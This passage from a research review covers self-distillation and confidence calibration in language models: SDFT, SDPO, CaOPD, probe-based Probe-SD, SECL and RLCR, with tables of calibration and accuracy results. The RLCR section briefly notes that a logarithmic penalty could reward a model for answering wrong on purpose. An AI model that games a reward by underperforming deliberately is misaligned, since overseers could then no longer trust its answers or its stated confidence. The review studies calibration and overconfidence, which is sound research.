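| Qwen3-8B | Science, then tool use | Tool use | 0.352 → 0.253 | 35.2 → 10.6 | 0.000 → 0.510 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Science, then tool use | Tool use | 0.294 → 0.285 | 29.4 → −24.9 | 0.349 → 0.548 |

The first four rows are the best evidence that self-distillation can increase overconfidence. On a task it had not trained for, each SDFT model had a larger gap than the original model. Three of the increases were below one point, but Olmo-3-7B's gap on science questions grew by 8 points. This fits the argument about accuracy, since higher accuracy outweighed the rise in confidence on the trained task, but there was little or no gain in accuracy to offset it on a new one.

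CaOPD transferred unevenly. After training on science questions, both models were still overconfident by more than 30 points on tool use. These results suggest that much of what the models learned was specific to the task, whereas Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe CaOPD as teaching a general skill of judging one's own uncertainty.

Continued training gave better results, especially when science came last. SDFT had left Qwen3-8B unable to rank its tool-use answers, and CaOPD raised its ranking score from 0 to 0.510. For Olmo-3-7B, CaOPD overcorrected, turning 29 points of overconfidence into 25 points of underconfidence.

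### Fewer words of doubt

A language model can also express uncertainty while it reasons, by writing "wait" or "maybe" and then checking a step. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can remove these expressions and make the model worse at maths.

The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, with different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps". The last column is calculated from the two before it.

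| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

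Much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from shorter answers, but words of doubt also became a third as frequent per token. A model that can see the solution has little uncertainty to express. The question is what happens to a student that learns to write the same way without seeing the solution.

Kim, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written either with or without the solution in view. They then tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Training on answers written without the solution lowered its score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on answers written with the solution lowered it to 20.2%. All the training answers were correct in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the model reasoned in them.

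SDPO had a similar effect. With full solutions as privileged context, it lowered the AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO also reduced the average entropy of the model's predictions from 0.378 to 0.248, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues' second proposition would suggest. However, entropy barely changed in Qwen3-8B without its long reasoning mode (from 0.100 to 0.099).

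One of the AIME problems shows how a missing check can cause an error. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It had left out the other condition, that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. The model trained with GRPO kept checking its work and found the right answer, 45.

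Kim, Luo and colleagues penalised the ten words during GRPO training to test whether losing expressions of doubt is itself harmful. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is evidence that losing these expressions lowers accuracy, but the penalty may also have discouraged the checking that usually follows them. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty (2026)* reports a similar decline, from 50% to 30% on AIME, when the same model was fine-tuned on its own answers with expressions of doubt suppressed.

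Simple remedies did not solve the problem. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty only raised its count of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4, and the student still did much worse on AIME. Letting the teacher change slowly with the student, as SDPO normally does, made the decline worse. The teacher and student each become more certain by learning from the other, a feedback loop like the repeated-round collapse described earlier.

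The harm depends on the task. SDPO succeeded in chemistry on a dataset with only six main types of question, and the test questions were the same types. The maths training set had 14,000 varied problems, and the tests contained unfamiliar ones. When Kim, Luo and colleagues trained on at most 128 maths problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on them with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, the models trained on the fewest examples lost the most accuracy.

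These experiments measured accuracy, entropy and choice of words, but not calibration. A model that writes "maybe" less often is not necessarily overconfident in its final answers. But if expressing doubt leads the model to check its work, doing so less often can make its answers less reliable.

### What the solution contributes

OPSD improved maths scores in the original study, which seems to conflict with these findings, but the two studies used different setups. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering or skip this step, and the original study turned this reasoning on for the teacher and off for the student. Kim, Luo and colleagues point out that this resembles ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher. When they repeated this setup with the smallest model, accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. When they turned reasoning on for both teacher and student, accuracy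 fell throughout.

Qiu and Agarwal separated the effect of the reasoning mode from that of the solution. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on five sets of competition problems. OPSD brought no lasting improvement when the teacher and the student used the same mode. The largest gains came when the teacher used the reasoning mode and the student did not, and these gains did not depend on the solution. Students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than students whose teachers also saw the solution, although the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

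On problems that the models had failed in 12 earlier attempts, seeing the solution raised the teacher's success rate from at most 3% to between 41% and 64%. But it did not make the teacher's token probabilities a better guide for the student. *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* (2026) adds that the teacher's uncertainty is a poor guide to which of its targets to trust.

Scores on small benchmarks are noisy, so these results need caution. Robert and Qader note that one AIME problem is worth more than three points and that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. Kim, Luo and colleagues, and Qiu and Agarwal reduce this noise by averaging many answers per problem. The fall from 50% to 30% in the earlier fine-tuning experiment is a difference of six problems, measured with one attempt per problem.

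Other work tries to pass on the information in the solution without changing the student's style. *iSDFT* (2026) limits the teacher's influence, because SDFT treats the teacher's prediction at each token as the complete target rather than just a direction to move in. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) uses two teachers, one that sees a correct solution and one that sees a wrong one. Both write with more confidence than the student because each has a solution to follow. Training moves the student towards the first and away from the second, so the shifts in style largely cancel while the difference in correctness remains. This improved accuracy on maths and logic tasks, and answer length stayed stable.

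## Teaching a language model to state its own confidence

CaOPD corrects a model's stated confidence by measuring how often the model answers each question correctly. But a model may already compute a better estimate than the one it states. In that case, self-distillation could train it to state the better one.

### An estimate inside the model

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, looked for such an estimate in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Both write out their reasoning, then give an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state h from just before the answer and fitted a linear probe to it:

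probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

They fitted the weights w and the constant b on about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Another language model had already graded the answers. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on new TriviaQA questions and three other sets of factual questions. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

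| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 |

The probe's low ECE on TriviaQA is weak evidence of a hidden estimate, because the probe used graded TriviaQA answers. Isotonic regression, fitted to the stated confidence on TriviaQA, also reduced ECE there to 0.013, but it left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three sets. The probe stayed well calibrated on those three. It also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did on all four sets, which rescaling that confidence can't do.

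The probe also detects more than visible signs of doubt. A similar formula based on response length, hesitation words, token probabilities and stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.332 on the three unfamiliar sets.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a smaller gap in an eight-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. ECE was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities, though both ranked the forecasts about equally well. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

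### Probe-SD: replacing the stated number

Most users of a language model have no access to its hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore use the probe only to prepare training data. Their method, Probe-SD, works as follows:

1. The reasoning model writes 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions.
2. The probe scores every response.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions a confidence. It leaves the answer and the rest of the reasoning alone.
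4. Another language model checks that the wording still fits the new number. At most one response per question passes into the training pool.
5. The base model, which is the version from before training as a reasoning model, learns to reproduce 10,000 of these responses.

In one example, Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with a confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. Probe-SD does not correct facts, so the training example still gives York as the answer, but with a confidence of 66 to match the probe's score of about 0.66.

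The new number is a soft target because it divides probability between "right" and "wrong". It also contains some outside information, since the probe learned from graded answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns give averages over the three unfamiliar question sets.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
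| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model with isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Student, confidence not replaced | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Student, measured accuracy as label | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Student, share of matching answers as label | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Student, probe score as label (Probe-SD) | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe itself | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

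The key control is the student in the third row, which learned from the model's own responses with the stated confidence unchanged. It stayed almost as miscalibrated as the original, so the improvement in calibration came from changing the confidence targets, not from training on the model's own output. Probe-SD also raised accuracy by about two points, but so did training without the new confidence numbers. Xi and colleagues attribute this gain to starting from the base model, which recalled the relevant fact more often.

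Starting from the reasoning model instead is closer to strict self-distillation, and it gave an ECE of 0.135 on the unfamiliar sets. Results for Ministral-3-8B were similar, with ECE falling from 0.634 to 0.140.

The student did not fully match its teacher. Someone with access to the hidden states would get better calibration by using the probe directly.

Xi and colleagues also compared Probe-SD with ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence number, using graded answers and a penalty based on the Brier score. On the unfamiliar sets, ConfTuner had a slightly higher ECE (0.125) but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.815. However, when a response's reasoning also included a confidence, ConfTuner's final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

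### Why more accurate labels taught less

The label in the fourth row of the table is the share of the model's 20 responses to a question that were correct. It estimates the model's true success rate better than the probe's score does. With ten responses per question, its typical error was 0.077, against 0.187 for the probe's average score. Yet the student trained on this label had twice the ECE on unfamiliar questions as the student trained on the probe's scores.

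To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated each method's ranking of the training examples from the values it assigns. They then trained students on every combination of ranking and values.

| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | Measured accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Measured accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Probe | Measured accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 |
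| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The probe's less extreme values helped on familiar questions, but only its ranking of the questions made a large difference on unfamiliar ones. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn this ranking because it comes from information the model already represents. Measured accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state does not contain.

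Suppose two obscure questions produce nearly the same hidden state, but the model answers one correctly in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in only 2. Their labels based on measured accuracy are 0.90 and 0.10. A student can match both labels only by memorising the two questions, and it has no basis for choosing a high or low number on a new question of this kind. The probe assigns both questions a label of about 0.50, which is right on average and easier to learn.

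Two other results fit this explanation. On training questions, students reproduced the probe's labels more closely (correlation 0.920) than measured accuracy (0.858). In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, students trained on measured accuracy also varied more in their stated confidence when they answered the same prompt repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 0.198, compared with 0.088 for Probe-SD.

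Most of the benefit of the probe's ranking came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly. On those questions, stated confidence averaged 0.29 for the student trained on measured accuracy and 0.18 for the student trained on the probe's ranking combined with the other label's values. The explanation remains unproven. It assumes that the base model represents questions the same way as the reasoning model that the probe reads, and Xi and colleagues ran the combined experiment only on Qwen3-14B.

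CaOPD also takes its labels from measured accuracy. Although it updates them during training, they too worked better on the trained task than on a new one.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

The probe is much better at identifying questions the model can't answer than at telling which of several answers is right. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B's probe had an AUROC of 0.948 across all answers, but only 0.743 when it compared answers to the same question. Over all four question sets, the AUROC for answers to the same question was 0.650, hardly better than the 0.637 from counting how often each answer appeared.

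The probe is therefore of little use for choosing an answer. When the model answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the most common answer. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of the questions.

Xi and colleagues used this pattern by giving every response to a question that question's average probe score. This variant lowered ECE on the unfamiliar sets from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral-3-8B. It has the same limitation as CaOPD, which is that right and wrong answers to the same question get the same target.

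Confident misconceptions are harder to correct. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model kept choosing the same wrong option, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67, and the Probe-SD student's confidence was 0.69. If the hidden state does not distinguish false beliefs from true ones, a student trained on the probe's scores will not learn to tell them apart.

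### SECL: learning from a true-or-false check

A model can also supply a confidence target without a probe. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to the word "True". Their method, SECL, trains the model while it is in use:

1. The student answers a question and states a confidence.
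2. A frozen copy of the original model judges that answer and several alternatives separately. For open questions, the model generates four alternatives.
3. The teacher's score is the answer's probability of "True" divided by the sum for all the candidates. A temperature, fixed for each model, sharpens or flattens the scores.
4. If the stated confidence and the teacher's score are far enough apart, a small update moves the first towards the second.

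The comparison with alternatives matters because models tend to rate whatever answer they are given as true. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for its own answer, and 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the alternatives. These probabilities sum to 2.0, so at a temperature of 1 the score is 0.9/2.0, or 0.45. The score is well below 0.9 mainly because one alternative received a probability of 0.8. For Llama 3.2-3B, this step reduced the teacher's ECE from 0.161 to 0.065.

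SECL limits how far one question can move the student:

target = stated confidence + 0.5 × (difference from the teacher's score, limited to ±0.15)

If the student states 0.85 and the teacher's score is 0.45, the target is 0.775. SECL trains only when the questions seem to have changed. It tracks the entropy of the model's output, and when the entropy has stayed sufficiently above its running average, the next 50 questions become candidates for training. SECL used 6% to 26% of the questions this way.

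Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions, first on school maths, then general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. Each cell below gives the figures for the original model's stated confidence, the teacher and the SECL student, in that order. The last column shows the Brier score of a model that always states its average accuracy.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score, constant |
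|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170, 0.065, 0.050 | 0.510, 0.694, 0.587 | 0.292, 0.223, 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225, 0.120, 0.083 | 0.684, 0.718, 0.643 | 0.258, 0.211, 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256, 0.141, 0.056 | 0.558, 0.650, 0.548 | 0.314, 0.259, 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251, 0.154, 0.110 | 0.600, 0.675, 0.521 | 0.275, 0.227, 0.251 | 0.223 |

SECL cut ECE by 56% to 78%, and the student had a lower ECE than its teacher every time. Hedna and colleagues conclude that the student generalised beyond the questions it trained on. The small steps probably also helped, because they stop the student from copying the teacher's errors on individual questions. When Hedna and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B directly towards the teacher's scores, its ECE was 0.085, worse than the teacher's 0.065.

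But the student outperformed its teacher mainly on ECE. Its AUROC was lower on all four models, and its Brier score was worse on three. Giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a better Brier score than SECL on Gemma and Phi, and only a slightly worse one on the two Llama models. SECL therefore corrected the average level of confidence much more than it taught the models to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

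The result depends heavily on the quality of the teacher's signal. When Hedna and colleagues instead used agreement among ten answers as the target, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose from its original 0.170 to 0.432. A fifth model, Qwen 2.5-3B, had no better signal to learn from, because its true-or-false check was slightly worse calibrated than its stated confidence.

SECL updates a model without using correct answers, but setting it up requires them. Hedna and colleagues chose each model's temperature in preliminary runs, and comparing calibration errors across temperatures requires knowing which answers are right. For Llama 3.2-3B, the teacher's ECE ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on the temperature.

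### More confidence in an answer presented as its own

A model that judges its own answers may also favour them. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions, each with a possible answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

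The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "True", 18.1 by a stated percentage, and 26.8 by ratings from "very low" to "very high". The difference reached 46 points for one model and ranged from 8 to 22 points for GPT-5.2, a proprietary model.

The researchers presented each of the four options for a question as the model's own answer, so most of these answers were wrong and the model might never have chosen them. The higher confidence therefore came from how the answer was presented, not from the model choosing answers that were more likely to be right. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, without any training.

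This bias matters for any method in which a model supplies its own confidence labels. If the teacher judges an answer that appears as its own, its labels will probably be too high, and the student will learn them. SDFT and SDPO are at risk because their teachers state a confidence at the end of a response presented as their own. SECL's comparison with alternatives should cancel much of the bias if the model sees all candidates in the same role. Probe-SD is less exposed because graded answers set the level of the probe's scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test these training methods, so the size of the effect on a student is unknown.

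### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence without a teacher. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, the alternative to CaOPD from the previous section. Its reward subtracts a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

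reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 1 earns 0.20 on average, while stating 0.60 earns 0.36. In general, stating the true probability p earns p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

The form of the penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty can give the model a higher reward for answering wrong on purpose. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

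Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. The table also shows the average over six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

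RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, where ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse. RLCR rewards right and wrong answers to the same question differently, so in principle it can teach a model to tell them apart, which a single target per question cannot do.

However, RLCR needs a correct answer for every training question and many fresh responses from the model, and it can be hard to get working. Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B for up to 437 steps, and average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. They had done little tuning, so this is not a fair comparison with Probe-SD. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

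Another approach uses the model's self-assessment to decide which examples to emphasize in training. *Prospective Hindsight*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, gives extra weight to responses whose success or failure the model predicted wrongly. On science questions, the share of responses that failed after the model predicted success was between 20.9% and 24.9% at the end of training, compared with 34.2% for SDPO. Giving extra weight to all failures lowered the share to 25.0%, so the predictions themselves may have added little.

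### Transfer to other tasks

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers that a program or another model can check. Xi and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Hedna and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. To fit a probe of this kind for essays or open-ended advice, researchers would first have to decide what counts as correct.

A probe's ranking of answers can transfer to a new task even when its level of confidence does not. Xi and colleagues applied Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The probe ranked answers much better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.864 against 0.638. But its ECE was 0.398, because its confidence level reflected the model's 73% accuracy on TriviaQA, whereas the model solved 94% of the maths problems. The Probe-SD student did better, with an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE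 of 0.053. However, the model's high accuracy on MATH-500 makes this a weak test of overconfidence, since the original model's ECE was only 0.045.

SECL is designed to adapt to new tasks, but its results depended on the order of the tasks. It lowered Llama 3.1-8B's ECE from 0.225 to 0.083 with the four subjects in their original order, but only to 0.189 with the order reversed. On the science questions in the original order, SECL raised ECE for all four models. When Hedna and colleagues doubled the number of questions to 4,000, Phi 3.5-Mini ended with an ECE of 0.259, compared with 0.192 without SECL.
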